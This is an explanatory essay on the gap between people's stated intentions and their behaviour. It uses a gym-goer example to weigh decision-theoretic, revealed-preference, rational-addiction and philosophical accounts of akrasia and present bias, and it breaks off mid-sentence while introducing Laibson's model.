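# Why people act against their own stated goals, and whether they can be modelled as utility maximisers

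## What it means to act against one's own goals, and what a utility maximiser is

People often fail to do what they sincerely say they want to do. A woman tells her doctor that she wants to exercise and means to go to the gym three evenings a week. The gym is open, she is well, and she has the time, but she stays at home most evenings. People who intend to save money or finish a thesis often do much the same. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Plato, and psychologists have tried to measure how common they are. For economists, the cases raise a problem of method, because the standard economic model of a person is a utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option that best serves what it wants, given what it believes. A utility maximiser who wanted the benefits of exercise enough to make the effort, and who expected to get them, would go to the gym. So either the woman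 wants those benefits less than she says, or she doubts that exercise will bring them, or she is not maximising utility on the evenings she stays at home.

### How often people carry out their intentions

A person's stated goal is what she sincerely says she wants or intends. Psychologists usually study one part of this, the intention. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an intention as an instruction that people give themselves, either to reach an outcome (get fit) or to perform a particular action (go to the gym on Monday). It estimates that people act on their intentions about half of the time.

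Much of the evidence consists of correlations between what people say they intend and what they later do. Sheeran pooled ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53. Psychologists consider that large, but differences in intention still account for only about 28% of the differences in behaviour between people. More recently, Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, reported a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. The figure falls to 0.22 in studies that account for past behaviour, presumably because people who already exercise tend both to intend to exercise and to keep doing it. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people.

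Correlations cannot show that intentions cause behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then compared the groups' behaviour. They measured effects by *d*, the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. Even 0.36 may somewhat overstate the effect of intentions. In 15 further experiments, the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so some treatments evidently work in other ways, such as by raising people's confidence. Exercise looks harder to change than most behaviour. Conner and Norman cite a review of 11 experiments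 on physical activity in which intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15.

Another way to measure the gap is to count people. Sheeran sorted participants by whether they intended to act and whether they then did, and found that the mismatch came mainly from "inclined abstainers", people who meant to act but did not. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of physical activity in which 46% of those who intended to be active failed to follow through. The share was 35% in *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of 1,670 students. That study is a weaker test because the students reported their own current exercise and nobody checked their reports.

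These figures don't measure how often people act against a goal they hold at the time, because some people forget what they intended and others change their minds. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did so when they had to divide their attention. Jekauc and colleagues point to a study in which about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active occurred within the same person over time, and someone who intends on Sunday to exercise on Tuesday may no longer intend to by Tuesday. In research that Conner and Norman review, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable and at 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. Researchers also create part of the gap between intention and behaviour when they ask about a plan to "exercise regularly"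 over six months and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week.

Even setting all of this aside, people sometimes remember a plan, have the chance to act on it, and do something else. Sheeran and Webb describe people who justify an indulgence to themselves and so willingly undermine their own intentions. Without a more exact account of what a goal is, it is hard to say whether these people have changed their goal or acted against it.

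### Utility, belief and the axioms of choice

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, supplies such an account. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), in which a person likes Amsterdam least of three holiday destinations, Bangkok more, and Cardiff most. Any three rising numbers will record that order, but they leave open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and adjust the odds until she no longer prefers either. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. On a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok then has a utility of 3/4, because

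1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the lottery, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well for the three cities.

In ordinary life people aren't told the odds, so the woman deciding about the gym has to rely on her own beliefs. Decision theorists represent these beliefs as the probabilities she assigns to the possible outcomes. A utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it actually holds. Those probabilities may be wrong, so an agent with bad information can maximise expected utility and still do badly.

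The holiday example assumed that the person values lotteries at their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what that assumption requires. They set out four choice axioms, which are consistency rules for preferences:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
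- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both does not reverse that ranking.

They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries obey all four rules if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as she does. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to choices where the odds are not given. If a person's preferences are rich enough and obey Savage's own axioms, one can derive from them a utility function and a single set of probabilities that represents her beliefs.

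The axioms restrict how preferences fit together but put almost no limits on their content. A person who consistently ranks an evening at home above her long-term health breaks none of them. Contributors to the rationality forum LessWrong have a slogan for this, which is also the title of an entry there, *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs*. It means that rationality does not dictate what a person should want, although she can be mistaken about what she does want.

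### Describing choices and explaining them

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns how an observer can represent a person's preferences. The claim that the person has a utility function in mind and pursues it goes beyond the theorem. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these two readings behaviouristic and mentalistic. The behaviouristic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief merely summarise preferences, is more common among economists, while philosophers typically adopt the mentalistic reading and treat both as psychologically real.

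The behaviouristic reading often comes with the idea of revealed preference, the ranking of options that a person's choices imply if one assumes that she chose what she ranked highest. Choices are observable, and the axiom of completeness is satisfied automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. However, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* quotes a critic's general objection that if there is no gap between what an agent chooses and what she prefers, her preferences cannot explain what caused her choice. Saying that the woman stayed at home because she preferred to would only repeat that she stayed at home. She also could not act against her preferences on any single evening, because whatever she did would count as what she preferred. An observer could find only an inconsistency across several choices.

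On the mentalistic reading, what a person wants can conflict with what she does, but she doesn't have to calculate anything to maximise utility. Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose, not the mental process that leads to them. Someone who brushes her teeth out of habit, or sticks to a plan without reconsidering it, may be maximising expected utility very efficiently. Evidence that people rely on habits and rules of thumb is therefore weak evidence against the model. A better counterexample is a shopper who walks to the shop and forgets to buy soap, even though she could have bought it and doing so was the better option by her own beliefs and desires.

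### Three explanations of one evening at home

Suppose that the effort of going to the gym reduces the woman's utility by 10 units, and that staying at home is worth 0. She believes that exercise will bring her a benefit worth *V* with probability *p*, so the expected utility of going is *pV* − 10. If she is a utility maximiser and the two options are not tied, her staying at home shows only that *pV* is below 10.

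| Benefit (*V*) | Believed probability (*p*) | *pV* | Why she stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | Her goal is weaker than she says |
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 | She doubts that exercise will work for her |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | She fails to act on what she wants and believes |

All three rows fit what she did. Anyone who wants to model her as a utility maximiser must revise her stated wants or beliefs until staying at home comes out best. If we take her at her word about both, we have to accept that she chose badly and explain how she chooses in some other way.

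Watching her a little longer may not help. If a new gym opens next door and cuts the effort to 7, a woman with *V* = 8 and *p* = 1 will start going, and so will one with *V* = 40 and *p* = 0.2, since the expected benefit is 8 in both cases. One could try to isolate her beliefs by offering her a bet on whether exercise will improve her health. Savage's theorem gives this approach some support, because it recovers beliefs and wants together, but only for a person whose preferences obey the axioms. It also requires preferences over some very strange options, including acts that nobody could perform. Richard Jeffrey's rival version of decision theory avoids those options, but in it the same preferences can fit two sets of beliefs that differ even on which of two events is more likely. The third row raises a further difficulty, since a woman who fails to act on her wants at the gym might also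 fail to act on them when she bets. Whether any amount of behaviour could distinguish goals from errors is a separate question.

The best way to help her differs between the rows. Suppose a friend can get her to the gym every time by turning up at the door. If *V* is 8 and *p* is 1, she loses 10 units and gains 8 on each visit, so the friend leaves her 2 units worse off. If *V* is 40 and *p* is 1, the friend leaves her 30 units better off. If *V* is 40 and *p* is 0.2, the best help depends on whether her pessimism is justified. If exercise has a one in five chance of working for her, she is right to stay at home and needs a better exercise programme. If it is certain to work, she needs evidence of that, and once she believes it she will go without the friend.

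Research on "if-then plans" bears on which row is common. A person who makes such a plan decides in advance how to respond to a specific opportunity or obstacle, such as "if it is six o'clock on Monday, then I will go straight to the gym." Across 94 studies that Sheeran and Webb cite, people who made these plans did better at reaching their goals than people who had only formed an intention, with a *d* of 0.65. The plan gives people no new information about the benefits of exercise and no new reason to want them. Its success is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who fails to act has a weak goal or a pessimistic belief. But the people it helps may not have been choosing badly, since some had probably just forgotten, and the plan may have made starting easier for others.

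### Akrasia, and four views of the problem

Philosophers call the most puzzling version of the third row akrasia, or weakness of will. In Donald Davidson's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out, a person acts in this way when she does *b* intentionally, believes that she could do *a* instead, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. Forgetting to go to the gym does not qualify, and neither does a change of mind. Akrasia need not involve a dramatic loss of self-control. J. L. Austin gave the example of a diner at an Oxford high table who calmly takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse course. Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that people do, but he recognised that two plausible principles together seem to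 rule it out: people want most what they judge best, and when they act intentionally they do what they most want among the things they believe they are free to do. He tried to make room for akrasia by distinguishing the judgement that an option is better in light of all the reasons considered from the unconditional judgement that it is better. A person, he argued, can reach the first judgement without reaching the second.

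There are four competing explanations for cases like the woman's. The first is that choices show what people really want, so her *V* was never 40, whatever she told the doctor. The second is that people have several wants that conflict or change with time. A benefit worth 40 to her in January may then count for much less on a cold evening, when the effort is due at once (economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias"). The third is that people misjudge how to get what they want, so the problem lies in *p* and her other beliefs about the burdens and benefits of exercise. The fourth and most sceptical is that people have no single utility function to discover. If so, there may be no fact about whether *V* is 8 or 40 until something in the situation leads her to settle on an answer.

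## The view that choices show what people really want

The simplest explanation for the woman's evenings at home is that *V*, the benefit she would get from exercise, was never as high as 40. She can say that she wants to exercise without giving anything up, but going to the gym takes an evening and some effort, so economists tend to trust what she does over what she says. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, tells a story in which an economist and a friend pass a showroom full of sports cars. The friend says he would love to own one. The economist tells him that he wouldn't, since otherwise he would have bought one. Stafford objects that the friend obviously meant he would like one if he had the money. A defender of revealed preference can accept this, because we can infer what people want only from choices among options they could have taken, and the woman could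 have gone to the gym.

On this view, people can still be modelled as utility maximisers if the utility function includes whatever their choices show they care about, such as comfort, relief from a craving or their friends' good opinion. The approach has had some success even with addiction, which looks like the clearest case of people acting against their own goals.

### Testing whether choices fit a utility function

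In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure, and to work only with what people choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what became of the project. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that suitable restrictions on people's choices have the same implications for demand as the theory of preferences Samuelson had hoped to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite list of choices to construct a utility function, which Samuelson had wanted to do without.

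On this view, a person who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have left her with money to spare, she likes the first strictly more, assuming she always wants more of something. Suppose she spends £50 a month on gym sessions and films, and prices change after the first month.

| | Gym session | Film | What she buys |
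|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | £10 | £5 | 4 sessions, 2 films |
| Month 2, consistent | £5 | £10 | 6 sessions, 2 films |
| Month 2, inconsistent | £5 | £10 | 2 sessions, 4 films |

In the consistent case, she could have bought her first bundle again in month 2 for £40, so she prefers the second. Her choice in month 1 doesn't contradict this, because the second bundle would have cost £70 that month. In the inconsistent case, 2 sessions and 4 films would have cost £40 in month 1, but she chose 4 sessions and 2 films. In month 2 she could have had 4 sessions and 2 films for £40 but chose 2 sessions and 4 films, so she has revealed that she strictly prefers each bundle to the other.

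The rule she broke is the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It forbids any cycle of choices in which each bundle is revealed to be at least as good as the next and at least one is revealed to be strictly better. Afriat's theorem says that a finite set of purchases obeys this rule if and only if some utility function, on which more is better, would have led to exactly those purchases. For the consistent case, with *g* gym sessions and *f* films, one such function is

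*U* = the smaller of 10*g* + 5*f* and 5*g* + 10*f* + 10.

In month 1 she can spend at most £50, so 10*g* + 5*f* cannot exceed 50, and therefore *U* cannot exceed 50 either. Her 4 sessions and 2 films give her 50. In month 2 her budget limits 5*g* + 10*f* to 50, so *U* cannot exceed 60, and her 6 sessions and 2 films give her 60. No function of this kind fits the inconsistent case.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied the test to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely. The researchers scored people by how much their budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. The woman in the inconsistent case would score 0.8, because cutting both her budgets by a fifth, to £40, removes the contradiction. The Dutch participants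 averaged 0.881, a cut of about 12%. In an earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, and 60 people scored above 0.95. So in a simple task most people come fairly close to maximising some utility function, though many are not fully consistent.

The test is not very demanding. A few of the Dutch participants (29) put nearly everything in the same account every time. Their choices were perfectly consistent, but often meant buying points in the more expensive account when the cheaper one was just as likely to pay. When Choi and colleagues changed the score so that it also penalised favouring the more expensive account, the average fell to 0.733. They also found that older people scored about 0.05 lower than younger people, and that households had 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person managing their finances.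 The link with wealth is only a correlation, but it held when they accounted for income and education. They read these findings as evidence that people differ in how well they make decisions, as well as in what they want.

A bigger problem for the question of stated goals is that a woman who stays at home every evening also passes the consistency test. Her consistency shows that some utility function describes her choices, but that function may not describe what she wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who, because of a fault in his mental "operating system", systematically does whatever makes him least happy. He passes too, because his choices maximise a function that ranks his options in reverse order of how happy they make him. In a less extreme example, someone receives the files of two job candidates and picks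 whichever is on top. An observer who concludes that he chose the candidate he thought was better has misread him, however consistent his choices are.

### Rational addiction

Besides consistency, a defender of revealed preference therefore needs a utility function that makes psychological sense and predicts something that other theories do not. Becker and Murphy (1988) tried to provide one for addiction in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, arguing that even strong addictions usually involve "forward-looking maximization with stable preferences".

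In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on her consumption of the addictive good, *c*, on her consumption of everything else, and on a stock *S* that her past consumption has built up. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

*c* − δ*S*,

where δ is the speed at which the effects of past use wear off. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes her worse off overall, but it can also make the next cigarette worth more to her. She foresees both effects. The full price of a cigarette to her is therefore what she pays in the shop plus the value of the harm it will do her later.

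As an example, the table gives a hypothetical smoker's utility for one year. She becomes addicted if she smoked the year before.

| | Smokes this year | Does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Not addicted | 2 | 0 |
| Addicted | −1 | −6 |

Addiction lowers her utility whether or not she smokes, but it raises the value of smoking relative to not smoking from 2 to 5. Suppose she gives each year 80% of the weight of the year before. A loss of 1 in every future year is then equivalent to a loss of 4 today. If she has never smoked, she doesn't start, because she would gain 2 now but lose 4 later. If she is already addicted, she loses 5 in total by continuing (1 now and 4 later), whereas by quitting she loses 6 now and nothing afterwards. She therefore keeps smoking, which is the better option by her own preferences, even though she would have been better off never starting and can sincerely say so.

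She might have started because of a single bad year. If losing her job makes smoking worth 4.5 to her for a year, she gains 4.5 now by starting and loses 4 later. She remains addicted after the bad year ends. Becker and Murphy use the same reasoning to explain how peer pressure in adolescence, or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can leave someone permanently addicted to heroin or alcohol. They also use it to answer critics who say that their addicts would have to be happy. They reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using the drug.

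The full model lets people vary how much they consume. Becker and Murphy count someone as potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. With a quadratic utility function, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) α<sub>cS</sub> > −α<sub>SS</sub>.

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, α<sub>cS</sub> measures how much the stock raises the value of a little more consumption, and −α<sub>SS</sub> measures how steeply the harm accelerates as the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction. When the link between past and present consumption is very strong, the best plan is to consume either a lot or nothing, so the model implies that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly. Becker and Murphy see nothing special in smokers who say they want to quit but cannot, and compare them to single people who say they want to marry but cannot.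 They think both groups will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term losses. The invented smoker would quit if a clinic could reduce her short-term loss from quitting from 6 to 4.

Much of the evidence that Becker and Murphy cite shows that addicts respond to prices and expected harm. Eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, cigarette consumption per person was down by an estimated 34%, so many smokers evidently cared about harm far in the future. Their response to current prices is weaker evidence that they choose rationally. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls that Becker himself had argued in 1962 that people would buy less of a good when its price rose even if they did not choose rationally, because they could no longer afford some of the bundles of goods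 they might otherwise have bought.

The distinctive prediction is that future prices affect choices today. Suppose that in her bad year the woman learns of a tax that will take effect next year and reduce her utility by 1 unit for every year she smokes. If she starts now, her best plan is to quit next year, when she would lose 6 units, or 4.8 in today's terms. That is more than the 4.5 she would gain, so she doesn't start, even though cigarettes cost the same today as before. Someone who ignored the future would start anyway.

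Early tests seemed to confirm the prediction. One of them, *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990), also found that younger and less educated people behaved much more shortsightedly than others. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst) later applied the standard test to milk, eggs and oranges, and the test classified all three as rationally addictive. The test can wrongly indicate addiction when total consumption of a good changes slowly from one period to the next. Economists have since proposed a modified test that does not classify milk as addictive.

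The best evidence comes from *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000), which showed that the earlier results were fragile and introduced a more direct test. Gruber and Koszegi looked at cigarette taxes that US states had enacted but not yet brought into force, and found that consumption fell after the announcement, so smokers do look ahead. But they also showed that the same prediction follows if smokers' preferences are inconsistent over time, so that they want to smoke less in future than they will choose to when the time comes. The two models imply very different taxes. If smokers are consistent, the government should tax them only for the harm they do to others, but if they are inconsistent, it should also tax them for the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Koszegi estimate adds at least a dollar a pack.

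### The addict at gunpoint

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) that addiction, along with much else that psychiatrists treat, is an unusual preference and not an incapacity. The title refers to Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who denied that mental illness is real illness. Caplan's argument builds on the thought that if a smoker quits when the price is high enough, it seems odd to say that she couldn't have quit before. Economists distinguish what a person prefers from the constraints on what she can do, and Caplan tells them apart by imagining a gun held to her head. No threat will make a paralysed man walk, so on this test he faces a constraint. A heavy drinker would put down his glass, so he was able to stop all along and preferred to drink.

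The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) that this reasoning would also count many ordinary illnesses as preferences. Someone in bed with flu could usually get to work at gunpoint, but nobody thinks that flu is a preference for staying in bed. Flu makes going to work far more unpleasant than usual, and the patient would gladly be rid of it. Addiction could work in the same way. In the smoker's table, the −6 for a year without cigarettes would then measure how unpleasant her addiction makes quitting, and she would remove that unpleasantness if she could. Alexander also stresses that many patients hate what they are doing and ask for help to stop. Caplan gives such statements little weight, because people tend to say what others approve of.

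Caplan is right that most addicts can stop in the sense his test measures, and the evidence on prices and taxes supports this. But the ability to stop is also part of akrasia as Davidson defined it, since an akratic person believes she could do what she judges to be better. An addict who would stop at gunpoint might be doing what she thinks best when she continues without the threat, or she might be failing to. The gun gives her an overwhelming new reason to stop, so stopping then cannot show whether her old reasons to stop were already good enough by her own standards.

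### Stated goals as a way to impress others

Caplan's answer to Alexander depends on the idea that people describe their goals in order to look good. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson develop this idea in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people often act from selfish motives and hide this even from themselves, because a person who believes her own flattering story tells it more convincingly. On this account, the woman who tells her doctor that she intends to exercise may be sincere, and she gets some credit for being disciplined whether or not she exercises.

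Medicine is one of Simler and Hanson's main examples. People say they seek medical care to become healthier. Simler and Hanson think care is also a way to show and receive concern, as when a parent kisses a child's bruised knee. If so, people should use more medicine than their health requires and take little interest in aspects of quality that nobody else can see. For the first prediction, Simler and Hanson rely on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s and randomly assigned several thousand Americans to more or less generous insurance. Those who received free care used much more of it but were, on average, hardly any healthier. For the second, they cite a study of patients about to have dangerous surgery. Only 8% were willing to pay $50 to learn the death rates of local surgeons and hospitals, which varied by a factor of three.

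These results do not show that people care about something other than health, because people who care only about health could make the same choices if they were mistaken about what promotes it. A patient who wrongly trusts all surgeons equally has no reason to pay $50 to compare them, and one who wrongly thinks that every extra test helps will accept any free test. The RAND experiment also tested the additional care that people use when it is free, so it is weak evidence about the value of medicine as a whole. The wish to impress others is a poor explanation for why some people privately pay to restrict their own later choices, which looks like an attempt to achieve their stated goal.

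### What choices show when beliefs are unknown

The medical examples illustrate a general objection to revealed preference, made by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from her choices alone. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next. The same problem arises with the woman at home, since either a weak goal or a pessimistic belief would keep her there.

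The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the most developed reply. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that economists must take some account of beliefs, but only to describe the options as the person herself sees them. Preference can then still be nothing more than choice between options described in this way. Sam chose what she took to be avocado cream, so that is what she prefers. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) adds an argument against treating preferences as states of mind. To predict choices accurately, a model has to rank very specific options, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for a flatmate. Few people have attitudes that detailed. People also choose out of habit, impulse or duty, and researchers have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. A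 theory that merely summarises consistent choices can cover all these cases without any assumptions about what goes on in anyone's head.

Beck does not think this succeeds. Thoma includes in the description of an option any feature that would change what the person chooses if she thought it was present. Beck argues that such a feature changes her choice because she cares about it, so Thoma is still relying on motives without calling them that. Summaries of past choices can also mislead. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to calm her nerves. An economist who had seen her only on ordinary days would record that she always prefers coffee, and would wrongly predict that she will drink it before an important meeting.

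Even if Thoma is right about economics, her defence doesn't support the claim that the woman never *really* wanted to exercise, because that claim is about the woman's state of mind. On Thoma's reading, "she prefers to stay at home" describes what the woman chooses, and it could be true even if she judges every evening that she ought to go.

### Whether the theory rules anything out

*Private and Public Preferences* makes a similar point about a man who joins a riot against the government. It is a truism that he would rather riot than not. It doesn't follow that he wants a new government, since he may have joined only because staying out seemed dangerous. Critics of utility theory complain that its defenders move between these two kinds of claim. On this account, the defenders start with an interesting claim about what people want, then add another item to the utility function whenever someone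 produces a counterexample, until the theory is reduced to the truism that people do what they do.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, support the complaint with a theorem. Any pattern of choices, combined with any claim about which situations make a person better off, is consistent with her maximising utility. Suppose someone always chooses cake over a painful early death. Her choices cannot show that she is better off for having the option of cake. Her well-being might depend on which options she has as well as which she takes, as economists assume when they model temptation and treat a person as better off without the option of sweets. She might therefore be happiest if death were her only option. We reject that possibility because of common sense, not because of evidence from her choices.

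The consistency test has a similar weakness. The woman's contradictory purchases of gym sessions and films fit a utility function if she liked the gym less in month 2, so counting them as a failure requires assuming that her tastes stayed the same. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* declines to assume this, and accepts that it must then give up transitivity as well. No sequence of choices can refute that version of revealed preference, but it also gives no reason to expect the woman to do tomorrow what she did today. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* argues that inferring desires from actions is not circular, because human action, unlike the motion of physical objects, is by its nature motivated by desires. That may be right, but it tells us only that some desire lay behind each action.

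A better reply is that particular models can rule out a great deal even if the general framework rules out nothing. Becker and Murphy specified what their utility function contained and derived a falsifiable prediction about taxes that had not yet taken effect. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers the related charge that a preference cannot explain a choice if it merely describes it. On the view of explanation that Vredenburgh favours, a theory explains by unifying many facts, so a single ranking can help explain many choices even if it does not cause them. This seems right so long as the ranking is much simpler than the list of choices it summarises, but it does not help explain a single choice, such as spending one evening at home.

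Kőszegi and Rabin suggest how to tell when someone has added too much to a utility function. A gambler might bet on heads after three tails in a row and on tails after three heads. The obvious explanation is that she thinks the other side is "due". One could instead say that she makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on heads after tails and on tails after heads. Both explanations fit her bets, but only the first lets us predict how she will bet in other situations. The second needs a new taste each time she does something new. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that economists are often right to find a sensible motive behind what others call a mistake, but they object when the resulting explanation is less realistic and harder to apply.

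By this standard, we can reasonably add a dislike of cold evenings to the woman's utility function, because it predicts that she will go to the gym more often in summer. We could even explain why if-then plans work by supposing that she dislikes having to decide each evening whether to go. In that case, a class at a fixed time should help her about as much as a plan does, and if it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

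## The view that people have several wants that conflict or change with time

If the woman has several wants, she could sincerely plan to exercise and still stay at home, because she can make plans based on one want and act on another when the evening comes. A dislike of cold evenings might explain why she stays at home, but not why she keeps planning to exercise or why she might pay someone to make her do it.

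Plato took this view in the *Republic*. He pointed out that some thirsty people refuse to drink, and argued that one thing cannot move towards a drink and away from it at the same time and in the same respect. He concluded that the thirst and the refusal must come from different parts of the soul. He counted three parts: reason, appetite, and a "spirited" part responsible for anger and shame. His example of such a conflict is Leontius, who notices some corpses outside the city wall, longs to look at them, feels disgusted with himself, and finally runs up to them, cursing his eyes.

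On Plato's view, people act against their better judgement because appetite sometimes overpowers reason. This makes it less clear why the action is still their own. If the woman's appetite for comfort simply overpowers her reason, she hardly seems to choose to stay at home.

### Davidson's two principles

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Donald Davidson tried to explain how people can intentionally act against their own better judgement. Two of his principles seem to rule this out: that people want most what they judge best, and that they intentionally do what they most want.

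Suppose the woman judges it better to go to the gym than to stay at home. It follows that she wants to go more than she wants to stay, so she will go if she does either intentionally. She therefore cannot intentionally stay at home, and akrasia looks impossible.

One way to explain how akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, is possible is to deny that judging an action best and wanting to do it have any special connection. R. M. Hare, who thought akrasia was impossible, objected that judging an action to be best would then be like judging a stone to be the roundest one nearby. Nobody finds it odd when a person judges one stone the roundest and picks up another, but people do find akrasia odd.

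Davidson kept both principles and relied instead on his distinction between judging an option better in light of all one's reasons and judging it better unconditionally. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on weakness of will, Sarah Stroud compares the akratic person to Hercule Poirot when he sees that all the evidence implicates Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

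The two principles concern only unconditional judgements, so they allow for a woman who sees that her reasons as a whole favour the gym but never concludes that going is better. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she may instead base an unconditional judgement on only some of her reasons. The thought of a warm sofa may lead her to conclude that staying at home is better, even though she would admit that her reasons taken together favour going. She has not contradicted herself, but Davidson still counts her as irrational because she breaks his "principle of continence", which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons.

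Most later philosophers think this leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is best, but he drinks anyway. Davidson did not insist on the exact wording of his principles, according to notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but any principles close to them imply that a case like Sam's is impossible. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrased the problem, and that we should give up the principle that people always want most what they judge best.

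Alfred Mele gives up the strict link between judging something best and wanting it most. He argues that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly she rates it, and that people often want immediate rewards more than they think those rewards deserve. Critics reply that a want which moves her regardless of her own assessment starts to look like a compulsion. Mele's view still seems better, because it allows for Sam, and a looser link is enough to explain why akrasia is puzzling. If people usually want most what they judge best, exceptions will seem strange but still be possible. On Mele's view, though, the woman has two rankings on the same evening, one of what she thinks best and one of what moves her. A utility function that an observer infers from her choices will capture only the second.

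### Akrasia and broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that when people ordinarily speak of weakness of will, they usually mean giving up too easily on a resolution, rather than akrasia. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand feelings that a person expects to have later. Suppose the woman resolves on Sunday to go to the gym on Monday, knowing that she will be tired after work. If she stays at home because she is tired, she has given in to the feeling that she made the resolution to resist. Nobody would call her weak-willed if she stayed at home because she had broken her leg.

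Akrasia is acting against what one thinks best at the time, while weakness of will, in Holton's sense, requires only acting against an earlier resolution. Someone who on Monday evening breaks a resolution she made on Sunday may have persuaded herself by then that a night off would do her good, in which case she is weak-willed but not akratic. Alison McIntyre points out that if akrasia were always the more serious fault, people could escape the charge by making up excuses and coming to believe them. She thinks it is usually better to give in without self-deception.

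But not every broken resolution is a failure. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Keeping that resolution would be more foolish than breaking it.

### Present bias

Economists have a model of people who sincerely plan on Sunday to exercise on Monday, but prefer not to when Monday comes. Suppose a visit to the gym lowers a woman's utility by 6 units that day and raises it by 10 the next. If she gives every day equal weight, the visit is worth 4 units to her whenever she thinks about it.

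Most people give less weight to later costs and benefits, but this alone won't make a plan reverse. If each day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, a visit that looks worthwhile on Sunday still looks worthwhile on Monday. The psychologist George Ainslie argued that the weight people give to a reward instead falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, along a curve called a hyperbola. David Laibson popularised a simpler version in 1997, in which a person values the present and future as

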